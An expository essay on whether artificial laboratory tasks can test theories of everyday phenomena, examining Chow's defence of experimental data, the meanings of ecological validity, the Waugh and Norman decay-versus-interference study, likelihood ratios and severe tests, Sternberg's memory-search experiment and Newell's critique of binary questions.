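# Can artificial laboratory tasks test theories of real-world phenomena? Ecological validity and discriminating evidence

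## Laboratory tasks, theories and the meanings of "ecological validity"

Psychologists now use "ecological validity" to mean how closely a study's setting, materials and responses match those of ordinary life. Critics mostly say that laboratory experiments lack it, because participants press keys and recall lists under conditions they would not meet outside the laboratory. These critics argue that such tasks cannot test theories about ordinary life. Their opponents answer that a test need not resemble what the theory explains, and that being different can make it a better test. Most of this argument has been among psychologists, but artificial intelligence (AI) researchers now face a similar question about benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks and scoring rules they use to compare AI systems.

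The psychologist Siu Chow (1995), in *In Defense of Experimental Data in a Relativistic Milieu*, answered the charge that experimental data have limited generality because psychologists collect them in artificial settings. He compared an everyday example of forgetting with a 1965 experiment by Waugh and Norman. In the everyday example, a guest at a party meets six strangers in quick succession and, by the sixth handshake, has probably forgotten the first one's name. In the experiment, subjects listened to recorded strings of digits. When a tone marked a digit they had already heard, they had to say which digit had followed it the first time.

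One complaint is that the experiment, in which digits were recited in a monotone, was too unlike a party or any other everyday activity for its conclusions to apply to forgetting in real life.

Whether the complaint succeeds depends on what the task was for. Nobody doubted that people forget names, and Waugh and Norman wanted to decide between two explanations of why this happens. If they had instead wanted to demonstrate that people forget names learned in a hurry, digits would have been a strange choice, and Chow grants that the criticism would then be reasonable.

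The phenomenon is the real-world regularity that psychologists want to explain, in this case the lost name. A theory is a proposed explanation of it. Both theories at issue assume a short-term memory store that holds information for a few seconds, but in one new items push out old ones, and in the other old items fade with time. An evidential observation, in Chow's term, is an observation collected to test a theory, as distinct from the phenomenon that prompted the theory. In the digit study, it was the percentage of digits that people recalled correctly at different speeds and delays.

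Chow adds that psychologists seldom dispute the phenomena themselves, only the mechanisms behind them. This is often true, but Kvavilashvili and Ellis describe an exception in *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*. Studies in natural settings had often found that people remember better when they recall things in their own words than when they choose from a set of alternatives, while laboratory studies with word lists usually found the reverse. In 1994 Koriat and Goldsmith traced much of the conflict to scoring. The laboratory researchers had counted how many items people got right, while the field researchers had measured the share of people's answers that were right. People who recalled freely could also withhold doubtful answers, whereas people choosing among alternatives usually had to give one. Until researchers resolved this conflict, they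 could not be sure which regularity a theory of memory should explain, and Chow's division of labour assumes that they already know.

### Internal, construct and external validity

Methodologists have separate names for the different ways a study can go wrong. Internal validity is how far a study's design rules out other causes of the observed difference. Waugh and Norman read out their digits at two speeds and used the same high tone at both. If they had paired a high tone with the fast strings and a low tone with the slow ones, nobody could have told whether speed or pitch had affected recall.

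Construct validity is how far a measure captures the property that researchers take it to measure. In the digit task, a wrong answer counts as forgetting. But if some listeners never caught the digit because the fast strings were too fast for them, the score would reflect hearing as well as memory. Chow prefers the term "hypothesis validity" for experiments because "construct" suggests mental testing. He uses "hypothesis validity" to mean how far a study excludes rival theoretical explanations of its result.

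External validity is how far a finding holds for other people, settings, tasks and times. The benefit of spacing out practice has a good deal of it. In 1897 Jost had people learn nonsense syllables with 24 repetitions, and recall was three times as good when he spread the repetitions over twelve days instead of three. Kvavilashvili and Ellis recount that later researchers found broadly the same advantage for spelling lists and multiplication facts in classrooms, and for post-office workers learning to type postcodes.

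None of these definitions includes resemblance to ordinary life. Jost's finding generalized even though his syllables resembled nothing that anyone needs to learn. Later studies had to establish this, because the original experiment alone could not have shown it.

### Three senses of ecological validity

Egon Brunswik, a psychologist of perception, coined the term "ecological validity" for the correlation, in a perceiver's environment, between a cue and the property it indicates. Perceivers have no direct access to objects, so they have to treat features of the stimulation that reaches their senses as fallible cues to those objects.

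One such cue is nearness. Lines that lie close together in the visual field often belong to the same object, and Brunswik and Kamiya (1953), in *Ecological cue-validity of proximity and of other Gestalt factors*, applied the idea to this cue. ("Gestalt factors" are the features by which viewers group parts into wholes.) Some invented figures show how the measure works. Suppose a researcher takes 100 pairs of lines from photographs of ordinary scenes, 50 pairs close together and 50 far apart. Both lines belong to one object in 35 of the close pairs and in 15 of the distant pairs. The shares are 0.70 and 0.30. Because exactly half of all the pairs are close, and exactly half belong to one object, the correlation coefficient equals the difference between the shares:

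0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40

Nearness is a useful cue here but often misleads, because the correlation lies between 0, where nearness would be worthless as a cue, and 1, where it would never mislead.

The figure of 0.40 describes the environment, not the quality of an experiment. An experimenter could draw pictures in which near lines always go together, and participants would then be using a cue of validity 1, which they never meet outside the laboratory. Brunswik's remedy was to sample situations from the environment to which a conclusion is meant to apply, and he gave this method a separate name, representative design. In *Representative Design*, Hammond (1998) gives its fundamental rule, that researchers may generalize only to the kinds of circumstances or objects they have sampled. Later writers confused the cue correlation with the sampling method, and "ecological validity", the name of the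 first, gradually came to be used for the second.

Ulric Neisser, a founder and later critic of cognitive psychology, revived the term with another meaning in *Cognition and Reality* (1976). Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, quotes his definition, under which a theory or an experimental conclusion is ecologically valid if it has "something to say about what people do in real, culturally significant situations". This criterion applies to the theory or finding and does not specify how researchers should collect their evidence. If one of the two theories of short-term forgetting explains the forgotten name at the party, it meets Neisser's criterion, no matter what the digits sounded like. Chow reaches the same conclusion, arguing that ecological validity is a property of theories and that it is a mistake to ask for it in experiments.

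Neisser did ask for it in experiments too. In a passage quoted in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020), he warned that an artificial situation may differ from the everyday world in crucial ways, and that the results may then be irrelevant to the phenomena psychologists would really like to explain. This warning counts against a particular experiment only once someone has named a difference and given a reason to think it crucial. The guest at the party, for instance, is also looking at faces, making conversation and hoping to be liked. A critic of the digit study needs a reason to think that one of these changes how the guest forgets names, not just the observation that a party isn't a laboratory.

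Neisser was less careful two years later, when he opened the first International Conference on Practical Aspects of Memory in 1978. He made three complaints about laboratory research on memory, which Kvavilashvili and Ellis set out. First, he said, it had produced remarkably few discoveries, and even its well-established laws, such as that meaningful material is remembered better than meaningless material, would be obvious to a child in kindergarten. Second, researchers had neglected questions that matter to people, such as why they forget appointments or have no memories of early childhood. Third, the findings were unlikely to generalize, because the settings and materials had few counterparts in everyday life. Only the third complaint bears on whether an artificial task can serve as evidence. Laboratory psychologists could answer the second by studying new topics with the same methods,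 and in part they did.

In its third and now current sense, ecological validity means resemblance to the real world. Researchers who assess it systematically follow Mark Schmuckler's 2001 analysis and ask how natural the stimuli, the task or response, and the setting are. The digit study does badly on all three.

Kvavilashvili and Ellis find two ideas in this usage. One is representativeness, meaning that a study presents a phenomenon in a form and context like its everyday ones. The other is generalizability, meaning that the results hold in everyday life. A study can have either one without the other. Jost's syllables were unrepresentative, but the result generalized. In the opposite case, researchers asked people to remember to post a card or make a telephone call at a set time during their normal lives. The task was very natural, but the experimenters could not control who wrote themselves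 a note, or who remembered but could not be bothered. Kvavilashvili and Ellis consider generalizability more important. They point out that this leaves very little difference between ecological and external validity, and they question whether researchers should have revived the term "ecological validity" in the 1970s.

### The objection that the term is too vague

Holleman and colleagues go further and argue that the current notion of ecological validity cannot guide research at all. They found the term applied to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories, methods, data and phenomena, seldom with a definition. There is no agreed way to measure ecological validity, so a reviewer can criticize almost any experiment for lacking it, and one researcher may accept as valid what another dismisses.

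Researchers usually try to make "ecological validity" more precise by placing studies on two scales, from artificial to natural and from simple to complex. Holleman and colleagues think that neither scale is adequate. On naturalness, they cite a dispute from the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike had shut hungry cats in boxes that opened when the cat worked a latch, and found that they escaped faster over repeated trials. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not be expected to act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had merely called the boxes unnatural without identifying anything concrete that made them unfit. Holleman and colleagues side with Thorndike, perhaps a little too readily, since the smallness of the enclosure is a concrete feature and someone could have tried the experiment in bigger boxes. But Mills gave no account of cats' normal behaviour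 against which to judge their behaviour in the boxes.

Complexity is no better as a criterion. Vision scientists often use Gabor patches, blurred striped discs that a short formula describes completely. The patch is simple to the scientist, who controls every property of it. But a participant who has to look at hundreds of them in a brain scanner sees a dull, stripy blob, and would find a photograph of a zebra far more familiar. There is also no rule for combining the scores for stimulus, task and setting into one total.

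Holleman and colleagues propose dropping the phrase "real world" and naming the context instead. They discuss a study in which pairs of people baked a cake together and seldom looked at each other. The researchers remarked that they could not generalize about how much partners look at each other "during any given real-world interaction". Holleman and colleagues argue that there is no such general category, and that researchers should describe attention in specific contexts, such as baking a cake, sitting in a waiting room or visiting a garage sale, before they make claims about all of them. Urie Bronfenbrenner proposed a similar rule in the 1970s, that the environment subjects experience should have the properties the investigator supposes it to have. By that criterion, a laboratory is a good place to study how small children react to a strange room but a bad place to study how they behave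 at home.

This seems right as criticism of a slogan, but it doesn't undermine Neisser's conditional warning, because a critic who names a crucial difference has already done what Holleman and colleagues ask. Their proposal also has a limitation, since we can't use a catalogue of contexts to predict what will happen in the next one unless some theory connects them. They acknowledge that a theory of how environments shape behaviour is the real challenge.

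### The dispute from the 1940s to 1991

Brunswik made his case for representative design in the 1940s, in a book whose enlarged edition, Brunswik (1956), appeared after his death. Neisser forcefully renewed the complaint against the laboratory in a 1976 book and a 1978 address. Douglas Mook answered in 1983 that many experiments are meant to show what can happen, and that nobody intends to generalize their results. Chow thought in 1987 that Mook might be conceding too much, and argued that an artificial observation may be exactly what a test of a theory needs. In "The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory" (1989), Mahzarin Banaji and Robert Crowder turned Neisser's charges against research in natural settings, which they said had produced no new principles of its own. *American Psychologist* published many replies in 1991. Some contributors defended Neisser and some his critics, but most, according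 to Kvavilashvili and Ellis, regarded the two kinds of research as complementary, and Endel Tulving called the whole affair a tempest in a teapot. Neisser had never proposed abandoning the laboratory, and he had softened his criticism by then; in 1988 he credited laboratory research on memory with a revolution of its own. Chow's position does not fit easily with the view that the two kinds of research are complementary, because he had claimed that close resemblance to a phenomenon can make an observation less useful for choosing between theories of it.

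## The argument that a good test should differ from what it explains

Chow's reason for thinking that resemblance can spoil a test fits into four numbered steps:

1. Rival theories of a phenomenon all fit that phenomenon, because psychologists proposed them to explain it and would have dropped any that did not.
2. The more closely another observation resembles the phenomenon, the more likely it is that all the rivals fit that observation too.
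3. An observation helps psychologists choose between theories only if it counts against at least one of them.
4. Psychologists who want to choose between theories should therefore look for an observation unlike the phenomenon.

The first three steps are premises and the fourth is the conclusion. Chow gave the argument in 1987. In 1995 he restated it with the stronger conclusion that the other things a theory explains are more helpful the more they differ from the original phenomenon. In *Experimentation in Psychology*, Chow (2002) contrasted two kinds of experiment. Practical experiments test whether a drug or a teaching method works where people will use it, and he thought these needed ecological validity. Theory-testing experiments check an implication of an explanation, and for these he called ecological validity "irrelevant if not detrimental".

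### The wet road

Chow illustrates the argument with an example from outside psychology. Someone finds a freeway wet and concludes that it rained. Someone else thinks a crew washed the road. Neither saw what happened, and the wet road fits both explanations.

They could check the streets of a nearby town, which closely resemble the freeway. But if those streets are wet, the first person can say it rained there too, and the second can say somebody washed them as well. Suppose instead that one of them climbs a ten-metre tree beside the road and feels the leaves at the top. The leaves would be wet if it had rained, but not if a crew had washed the road.

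In the 1995 version, where the puzzle is wet city streets, Chow adds that the floor of the bandstand in the park is also wet. This favours the other explanation, that cleaners hosed the streets. Cleaners could easily have wet the bandstand floor too, but rain could not, presumably because the bandstand has a roof.

The right observation to make depends on the theory being tested. Dry leaves would count against rain, and a dry bandstand floor would count against a thorough cleaning of the city. If both are wet, it may have rained before the cleaners came. Chow's two observers never consider this possibility, and the example is tidy partly because they treat their explanations as mutually exclusive.

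### Unnecessary, harmful or circular

Chow makes two claims about resemblance, and the example of the leaves supports the weaker one much better. The weaker claim is that evidence need not resemble the phenomenon. One good example is enough to establish this, and the leaves are one, because people draw conclusions about the road from them even though a leaf is not a road. This claim goes further than Mook's defence of experiments that nobody intends to generalize, because the conclusion from the leaves is about the weather and applies to the freeway as much as to the tree.

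The stronger claim is that observations generally become less useful as they come to resemble the phenomenon. No single example can establish a generalization like this. A psychologist could accept the weaker claim but reject this one, thinking that resemblance makes no difference and choosing tests on other grounds.

Chow also argues that using the phenomenon itself as evidence is circular. If the first observer infers rain from the wet streets and then cites the same wet streets as proof of rain, they have added no evidence, and the second observer can do the same for washing. This is correct, but it only rules out counting one observation twice. The streets of the next town are a new observation, however much they look like the freeway, so inspecting them is not circular. In 1995 Chow combined the two points when he wrote that evidential data are "not identical, or similar, to prior data".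 The charge of circularity supports "not identical", but he needs the argument about rival theories to support "not similar".

### Decay against interference

Chow's psychological example is the digit study, which Waugh and Norman reported in *Primary Memory* (1965). Most psychologists then explained forgetting by interference, in which new items push out old ones, but some had begun to argue for decay with time. Waugh and Norman thought both might well occur, and they designed the experiment to compare their effects.

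Four Harvard undergraduates listened to lists of 16 digits, read aloud at either one or four digits per second. A tone marked the last digit of each list, which had also appeared earlier, and the students had to name the digit that had followed it the first time. For example, if the list ended with 8 and 7 had followed the first 8, the answer was 7. To discourage rehearsal, the experimenters told the students to think only of the last digit they had heard.

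At a party, a guest who has met more people since the first handshake has also waited longer, so it is hard to tell which caused the forgetting. Presenting the digits at two speeds separates the effect of later items from the effect of time. The table shows what each theory predicts for two comparisons that the lists allowed. The count of later digits includes the one marked by the tone.

| What is equal | Slow list | Fast list | Prediction if only decay matters | Prediction if only interference matters |
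|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay of 2 seconds | 2 later digits | 8 later digits | Equal recall | Worse recall from the fast list |
| 4 later digits | 4 seconds | 1 second | Better recall from the fast list | Equal recall |

Recall fell steeply as the number of later digits grew, and speed had little effect. The curve that Waugh and Norman fitted to both speeds fell to a recall probability of about 0.07 after twelve later digits, corrected for guessing. Those twelve digits took twelve seconds in the slow lists and three in the fast ones. At equal delays, people therefore recalled less from the fast lists, as interference, but not decay, predicts.

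Chow says this result unambiguously excludes the decay theory. Waugh and Norman concluded more cautiously that interference was the main source of forgetting in their experiment. When they held the number of later digits constant, they found no statistically reliable difference between the speeds, but with four participants they could easily have missed a small one. The result is therefore strong evidence against a theory in which only time matters, but much weaker evidence against one in which time matters a little. Chow considers only two rival theories and leaves this one out, just as his observers leave out rain followed by washing.

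Waugh and Norman did not rely on digits alone. They proposed that people hold recent items in a small primary memory and may also transfer them, by rehearsal, to a larger secondary memory. If P is the probability that an item is in the first store, S the probability that it is in the second, and the two are independent, the probability R of recalling it is

R = P + S − PS

and therefore

P = (R − S) / (1 − S).

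Waugh and Norman estimated S from the middle of long word lists, because people asked to recall the words in any order have usually lost the middle ones from primary memory. In an invented example where people recall 10 per cent of the middle words and 55 per cent of those at a position near the end, P for that position is (0.55 − 0.10) / 0.90, or 0.50. Waugh and Norman did this for four sets of word-list data, two of them from Waugh's unpublished experiments. The values of P lay fairly close to the digit curve, although many fell outside its confidence limits.

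Chow recommends this kind of support, which he calls "converging operations", meaning a series of different experiments that test one theory. He prefers them to exact repetitions, which also repeat any flaw in the original design.

### Later research on the digit experiment

The experiment became textbook evidence that interference alone causes short-term forgetting. Altmann and Schunn (2012), in *Decay Versus Interference*, reconstructed the data from the original graphs and ran a test that Waugh and Norman had not reported. They found that the effect of presentation speed depended on how many digits came later (F(8, 24) = 5.12, p = .001). People recalled digits near the end of a list better when the list was slow, and earlier digits better when it was fast.

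Decay easily explains the second half of this pattern, because a digit far back in a fast list was presented more recently than one equally far back in a slow list. Altmann and Schunn explain the first half by combining decay with interference. In a slow list the older digits have faded more by the time of the test, so they interfere less with the recent ones. The data were 1,274 times as probable under a model with both decay and interference as under a model with interference alone (a Bayes factor of 1,274). But Altmann and Schunn acknowledge that another process that takes time might be responsible. Massaro had suggested in 1970 that slow lists give people longer to take in each digit.

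Two teams have since repeated the experiment with more participants. In *A Replication of Waugh and Norman (1965) Primary Memory study* (2020), Poitras, Péléja and colleagues again found that people recalled less when more digits followed, and that when only a few followed, they recalled more from slow lists than from fast ones. With seven or more later digits, speed made little difference, so they did not find the advantage of fast lists for older digits, the part of the pattern that most suggests decay. In *Decay or interference accounts of forgetting* (2022), Himi and Ferdous tested 34 students in Bangladesh and found better recall from the slow lists. Decay alone predicts the opposite when the number of later digits is equal, although Massaro's suggestion would explain the result.

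Memory researchers have not settled the larger question either. Ricker, Vergauwe and Cowan (2014), in *Decay Theory of Immediate Memory*, judged decay to be as controversial as it was in the 1950s and 1960s. Interference has problems too. Mercer (2025), in *Slowing forgetting in visual working memory*, showed people the same visual targets on many trials, which should have made memories from earlier trials interfere with later ones, but the repetition usually reduced forgetting over time. Waugh and Norman's experiment still gives good reason to think that later items cause most of the forgetting in this task, but it doesn't show that time causes none of it.

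### Refutation and auxiliary assumptions

Chow takes his account of testing from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute their theories. The logical form is modus tollens:

- If theory T is true, observation O will occur under condition C.
- Condition C holds, and O does not occur.
- Therefore T is false.

Dry leaves show that it did not rain, but wet leaves do not show that it did, because a heavy dew also wets them. Likewise, a theory that passes its test has not been proved, and Chow says that psychologists should accept it provisionally.

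The usual objection is that no theory predicts anything by itself. Deriving a prediction also requires further assumptions, called auxiliary assumptions. Chow raises this difficulty in a note. His example assumes that no high wind has dried the leaves faster than the road, and that leaves are not more absorbent than pavement. Rain followed by a strong wind might leave the leaves dry and the road still wet. When a prediction fails, the theory may be true and one of the auxiliary assumptions false.

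Chow replies that we can write the assumptions into the first line, so that it begins "If theory T is true in the context of assumptions X, Y and Z". Modus tollens then works as before, but it has a different conclusion:

not O, therefore not (T and X and Y and Z).

At least one of the four is false, and we can't tell which by logic alone. Chow says that this difficulty is not fatal to Popper's account, and he is right that refutation remains a valid form of argument. But he concedes most of the critic's point. The observers still need independent evidence that the morning was calm before they can conclude that the theory of rain is false.

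Chow's later papers are more practical. In 1995 he wrote that disputants who cannot assume a calm day should find a test that takes the wind into account. In 2002 he added that a single failed experiment is not enough to reject a theory, since researchers must first check that they ran it properly, for instance that they gave participants enough training.

The digit study needs such assumptions too. If the students rehearsed earlier digits during the longer gaps in the slow lists, they could have kept those digits from fading from memory. A decay theorist would then expect better recall from the slow lists at equal delays, which is what the experiment found. Waugh and Norman had told the students not to rehearse and, knowing that people find this hard, reminded them from time to time.

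Sometimes an auxiliary assumption determines which theory a result supports. Peterson and Peterson introduced a procedure in 1959 in which people see a short item such as three letters, count backwards in threes for some seconds, and then try to recall the item. The longer they count, the less they recall. Psychologists had generally taken this as evidence of decay, assuming that spoken numbers do not interfere with letters. Waugh and Norman assumed instead that each spoken number interferes as much as one digit in their lists, and two later sets of results then fell reasonably close to their own curve. They admitted that the assumption was arbitrary and could not fit the Petersons' original data.

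It can also be hard to say what a theory predicts. Kowialiewski, Lemaire and Portrat (2023), in *Similarity-Based Compression in Working Memory*, discuss a case involving chunks, groups such as the letters PDF that people can remember as one unit. Thalmann and colleagues had found that a chunk helps people remember the items after it but not the items before it. They took this as evidence against decay with rehearsal. They reasoned that a chunk is quicker to rehearse than three separate letters, so even a chunk at the end of a list should leave more time to rehearse the earlier items.

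Kowialiewski and colleagues then built a computer model in which memories decay unless attention refreshes them, starting with the weakest. When they gave the model groups of similar items, which people also remember as units, each group improved the model's memory only for the items that followed it. So the failed prediction may have come from an assumption about how rehearsal works rather than from decay.

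Auxiliary assumptions are a particular problem when a test is unlike the phenomenon. The observer who reasons from one wet street to another can assume that both dry in much the same way, but one who reasons from leaves needs to know about wind and absorbency. Similarly, a psychologist who reasons from memory for digits to memory for strangers' names must assume, among other things, that the same short-term store holds both. A very different test may distinguish better between the theories, but it also gives defenders of the losing theory more assumptions to blame for the result.

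### The premise that carries the weight

Two of Chow's premises are hard to dispute. A serious theory of the forgotten name has to fit it, and an observation that counts against neither theory cannot help anyone choose between them. But these premises imply only that psychologists need an observation for which the theories make different predictions. They leave open whether that observation should resemble the phenomenon.

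The conclusion that a good test should differ from the phenomenon depends on the remaining premise, that observations closer to the phenomenon discriminate less well between theories. Chow supports this premise mainly by contrasting the streets with the leaves. He also states it as a tendency, saying that the closer the observation, the "more likely" it is that both theories account for it. The leaves therefore do not prove the premise, nor would one lifelike observation that separated two theories refute it. To assess it, we need to ask how probable each theory makes an observation, and whether those probabilities are regularly closer together when the observation resembles the phenomenon.

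## When an observation tells two theories apart

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, measures how far an observation should change someone's confidence in one theory relative to another. The rule is simplest with odds: a theory three times as probable as its rival has odds of 3 to 1. If T₁ and T₂ are the theories and O is the observation, then

P(T₁ | O) / P(T₂ | O) = [P(T₁) / P(T₂)] × [P(O | T₁) / P(O | T₂)].

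The bar means "given". The left side is the odds after the observation, and the first bracket is the odds before it. The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation if the first theory is true divided by its probability if the second is true. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the more the observation discriminates between the theories. In these terms, Chow's disputed premise is that the more closely an observation resembles the phenomenon, the closer its likelihood ratio is to 1.

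Some invented numbers for the wet freeway seem to support him. Suppose rain and washing are equally probable at first, and the streets of the next town would be wet with probability 0.95 after rain and 0.90 after washing. The likelihood ratio is then 1.06, so finding the streets wet raises the probability of rain from 50 to 51 per cent. Suppose also that the leaves at the top of the tree would be wet with probability 0.95 after rain and 0.05 after washing. That ratio is 19, so finding the leaves wet instead raises the probability of rain from 50 to 95 per cent.

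But the figure of 0.90 is too favourable to Chow's argument. Chow writes that both theories account for wet streets "equally readily", which is true only because the second observer can suppose another washing after the streets turn out to be wet. Someone who supposed beforehand that a crew had washed this freeway had little reason to expect wet streets in the next town. If we lower the 0.90 to 0.20, the likelihood ratio is 4.75, and the wet streets raise the probability of rain to 83 per cent. The ratio depends on how probable each theory made the observation in advance, without any explanation added later to save the theory.

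### Where the predictions diverge

Two more observations show that an observation's resemblance to the phenomenon does not determine how well it discriminates between theories. Suppose a car has stood at the roadside since the evening before, and the road beneath it is dry. Rain usually leaves such a patch because it falls from above, while hoses usually drive water under the car. The patch therefore discriminates fairly well between the two, even though it is part of the road whose wetness needs explaining. Full storm drains look nothing like a road surface, but they don't discriminate, because water from either source runs into them.

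| Observation | Probability after rain | Probability after washing | Likelihood ratio | Rain, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next town's streets wet | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Treetop leaves wet | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 | 95% |
| Dry patch under the car | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3 | 75% |
| Storm drains full | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.06 | 51% |

The same thing can happen with forgotten names. A host could introduce six strangers to some guests within ten seconds and to others over a minute, then ask each guest for the first stranger's name. This is almost exactly the situation that prompted the theories. But both groups meet the same number of people, so decay predicts more forgetting in the slow group and interference predicts no difference. Suppose instead that a psychologist reads out lists of digits at a single speed. The task is unlike a party, but the delay and the number of later digits increase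 together, as they do at an ordinary party, so both theories predict that people will forget the early digits.

Psychologists should therefore look for a situation where the rival theories make different predictions. A test has to differ from the phenomenon in that respect, but being unlike it in general is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Chow's premise is still a reasonable rule of thumb, because possible causes tend to occur together in everyday life, and experimenters often need an unnatural arrangement to separate them.

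Unlikeness also has a cost, which the auxiliary assumption about wind makes easy to calculate. The figure of 0.95 for wet leaves after rain took a calm morning for granted. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a high wind, which would cut the figure to 0.40. The probability of wet leaves after rain is then

0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84.

The probability of dry leaves after rain is now 0.16 instead of 0.05. Finding them dry would reduce the probability of rain to 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent on a morning known to be calm. Doubt about an auxiliary assumption weakens the evidence but does not eliminate it, and an observer can restore its strength by checking the wind.

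### Risky predictions and severe tests

Philosophers and psychologists had made similar demands without likelihood ratios. Chow cites a 1978 paper by the psychologist Paul Meehl in support of his view of resemblance, but Meehl's main concern there was whether a theory's predictions are risky. He imagined a theory of climate that predicts rain sometime in April. Nobody would be impressed when it rained, but people would take the theory seriously if it correctly predicted which seven days would have rain. If every set of seven days were equally likely, a guess would have about a one in two million chance of being right.

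Most psychological theories make much weaker predictions, for example that one group will score higher than another. Meehl thought that in psychology almost everything is related to almost everything else, at least slightly, and he called these small relations the crud factor. If he was right, a study with enough participants will nearly always find some difference, and a worthless theory will predict the direction of that difference correctly about half the time. Even if a true theory would succeed 95 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is only 0.95 / 0.5, or 1.9. A successful prediction would then raise the theory's probability from 50 to 66 per cent.

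Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that data are good evidence for a hypothesis only if they fit it and come from a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have produced a worse fit if the hypothesis were false. Climbing the tree is a severe test of the theory of rain, because the leaves would have been dry 95 times in 100 if a crew had washed the road. Inspecting the next town is not a severe test under the first set of figures, because its streets would have been dry only 10 times in 100 if a crew had washed the road.

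Mayo, however, does not accept likelihood ratios as a measure of evidence, partly because anyone can invent a theory afterwards that makes the data certain. For instance, the theory that a crew washed the freeway and then hosed the treetops gives wet leaves a probability of 1, slightly more than rain does. A Bayesian answers that this theory was so improbable to begin with that the extra likelihood hardly matters. Mayo replies that its real fault is that nobody has tested it, whether or not it seemed plausible. The disagreement matters a good deal for judging theories that people devise after seeing the results, but less for choosing the next observation, since both accounts favor checking the leaves over the streets.

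### Sternberg's experiment and the model nobody had excluded

A likelihood ratio compares only the theories included in it. Suppose heavy dew could have wet both the freeway and the leaves, and that rain, washing and dew are equally probable at first. If wet leaves are as probable after dew as after rain, the probability of rain after observing them is 49 per cent. Wet leaves still favour rain over washing by 19 to 1, but the earlier figure of 95 per cent assumed that rain and washing were the only possible explanations.

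Chow's main psychological example in 1987 has this difficulty. Saul Sternberg gave people one, two or four digits to memorize and then showed them a single digit, the probe. They had to respond as quickly as they could to say whether the probe was "old", meaning that it belonged to the memorized set, or "new". Sternberg considered three models of how people search their memory:

- In the parallel model, they compare the probe with all the digits at once.
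- In the serial, self-terminating model, they compare it with one digit at a time and stop when they find a match.
- In the serial, exhaustive model, they compare it with one digit at a time and always go through the whole set.

The table shows the predicted total comparison time in milliseconds if each comparison takes 40 ms. In a self-terminating search, people stop when they find the digit, on average after searching about half the set, so the times for old probes rise half as steeply with set size as those for new ones.

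| Digits memorized | Parallel, old and new | Self-terminating, old | Self-terminating, new | Exhaustive, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 80 |
| 4 | 40 | 100 | 160 | 160 |

Response times rose in a nearly straight line as the set grew, at the same rate for old and new probes. Of the three models, only the serial, exhaustive one predicts this. The result is surprising because it implies that people keep searching after they have found the digit.

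The parallel model in the table is very simple, though. Townsend (1990) explained in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* why other parallel models do not predict a flat line. If comparison times vary from trial to trial, the slowest of four comparisons will usually take longer than the slowest of two, so someone who waits for all of them will take longer with a larger set. In models where the number of comparisons does not affect the average speed of each one, this increase shrinks with every added digit. Sternberg's line was too straight to fit those models, and he took it to rule out parallel search.

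He had not ruled out parallel models with a limited capacity that the comparisons must share. If four comparisons run together at a quarter of the usual speed, they all finish after 160 milliseconds, exactly when a serial search would. Townsend thought versions with fixed durations unrealistic, but random durations can give the same result. Suppose people have a total capacity v, measured in comparisons per second, and share it equally among the comparisons they have not finished. Suppose also that a comparison's chance of finishing in the next instant depends only on its current share. When k comparisons remain, each finishes at rate v/k, so the rate at which some comparison finishes is

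k × (v/k) = v.

The average wait for the next completion is therefore 1/v, however many remain, and the average time for n comparisons is n/v. A serial search that makes one comparison at a time at rate v has the same waits. The probability of every possible response time is the same under both models, so the likelihood ratio is always 1, and testing more people would not help distinguish them.

In 1969, Atkinson, Holmgren and Juola published a parallel model with random durations that mimicked serial search. Townsend showed in the early 1970s that serial and parallel models could each reproduce the other's relation between set size and response time, and he and Vorberg later proved equivalences for wide classes of both. Sternberg's result is strong evidence against parallel search with unlimited capacity, but it is no evidence against these limited-capacity models. More than a decade after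 the proofs, Chow still presented parallel search as requiring a flat line, with response time unaffected by set size.

Townsend complains that psychologists kept treating a rising straight line as proof of serial processing, often because the serial explanation was simpler. He adds that a flat line would have been much better evidence, because under certain conditions it strongly indicates parallel processing, whereas a rising line mainly indicates that capacity is limited. How well an experiment distinguishes two theories can therefore depend on its result.

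One of several other tests Townsend recommends uses two experimental changes, each slowing only one comparison, and a different one each time. Suppose each of two comparisons normally takes 100 milliseconds, and each change adds 50. In a serial search, the total rises from 200 to 250 with one change and to 300 with both, so the delays add up. If the comparisons run in parallel without affecting each other, the total rises from 100 to 150 with one change and stays at 150 with both, because the delays overlap. If the durations vary randomly, the second delay adds some time, but less than it would alone.

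Even this test would miss some models that mimic a serial search. In the capacity-sharing model above, slowing a comparison adds to the total work, so the delays add up as they do in a serial search. Townsend acknowledges that every method needs assumptions and advises researchers to use more than one method. When researchers at Indiana University tried the method on short-term memory search, the two changes together delayed responses by more than the sum of their separate delays, which is typical of neither standard model. Their laboratory's page *short term processing* reports that serial and parallel models could both fit the data well under specific assumptions.

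### Newell's complaint about twenty questions

Failures like this led Allen Newell, a computer scientist and psychologist, to doubt the strategy of testing theories in pairs. His paper *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (1973) commented on a set of conference papers that he admired but whose results he could not put together. He wrote that psychologists discover a phenomenon and then ask a two-way question about it, hoping to settle one question after another as in the parlour game. He listed 59 phenomena, including Sternberg's two findings, and 24 two-way questions, including serial versus parallel processing, exhaustive versus self-terminating search, and decay versus interference. He saw no sign that the questions ever got settled.

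Newell took his example from an article he had just received. People who hear three items in the left ear and three in the right at the same time find it easier to report the items from one ear and then the other than to report them pair by pair. Donald Broadbent had explained this by the time it takes to switch between channels, and hundreds of papers followed over 18 years. In the new article, Wingfield and Byrnes proposed that the items decay for different lengths of time in the two kinds of report. Newell did not judge whether they were right, but he was confident that their article would not settle the matter.

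He gave two main reasons for the lack of progress. One was that people can do the same task by quite different methods, depending on their goals and on small details of the instructions. Until researchers know which method a person used, someone can always propose a different one. Averaging over people who used different methods may also produce a regularity that is true of none of them. The other reason was that later papers keep only a rough verdict from each experiment, such as "supports serial search", and omit the details that would show whether two experiments are comparable.

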